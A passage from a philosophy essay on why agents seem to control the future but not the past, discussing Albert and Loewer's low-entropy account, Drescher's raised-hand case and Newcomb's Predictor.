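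Anyone applying the test to the raised hand would have to become a Predictor. They would have to learn the state of the universe a billion years ago, calculate what it leads to, and tell Drescher the result. If he then did the opposite out of contrariness, the calculation must have left out the effect of telling him.

### Why control seems to run forward

As far as anyone knows, the fundamental laws of physics make almost no distinction between past and future. In a deterministic theory, the present state fixes earlier states just as firmly as later ones. It is therefore puzzling that people have so much influence over the future and apparently none over the past.

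The philosopher of physics David Albert offered an explanation in *Time and Chance* (2000), and Barry Loewer developed a similar one. Albert's explanation assumes that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, which roughly means that it was highly ordered. He illustrates the effect of such an assumption with billiard balls. If you know that a ball was moving ten seconds ago and is at rest now, and that only collisions slow it, you can infer that it hit something in between. Small changes in your assumptions about where the other balls are now won't alter that inference. But whether the ball will be hit in the next ten seconds depends on exactly where all the balls are and how they are moving.

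Our knowledge of the beginning of the universe works like the knowledge that the ball was moving. It lets us read footprints, photographs and memories as records of what happened, and many records agree about the same event. If your hand had been in a different position just now, all those other records would still exist, so the large-scale past would have been much the same. The future might have been very different, because there is no comparable condition on the far future.

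Albert accepts that your choices may make a difference to the microscopic past. But he denies that this amounts to control, because you can't knowingly use it to gain anything. You don't know which particles would have been elsewhere, and it wouldn't matter to you if you did. Alison Fernandes has argued that his account still allows cases in which an agent could use such influence, so explaining why we lack control over the past may also require considering how deliberation works.

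If control required only dependence, Drescher would control the universe of a billion years ago by scratching his nose. Albert's stricter standard seems closer to what people ordinarily mean, but it doesn't require much knowledge. You can control a lamp without knowing how it is wired, as long as you know which act goes with which result, can perform either act, and care which result you get. Drescher meets the first two conditions because he defined the past fact by what his hand does, and he meets the third only because he has a whim.

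Ahmed's bookmaker and Newcomb's Predictor both make money depend on details of the past that would otherwise matter to nobody. The Predictor also reads those details early and turns them into something large, a box that either holds a million dollars or is empty. The box's contents are then a record of those details, and Albert and Loewer hold such records fixed when they ask what a decision would influence. By their method, you have no control over what is in the closed box, because it belongs to the present state of the world, which your decision doesn't alter. The timeless agent replies that this particular record was made from her own reasoning and should vary with it. The physics explains why such records are so rare, but it doesn't settle whether she may let one vary when she encounters it.
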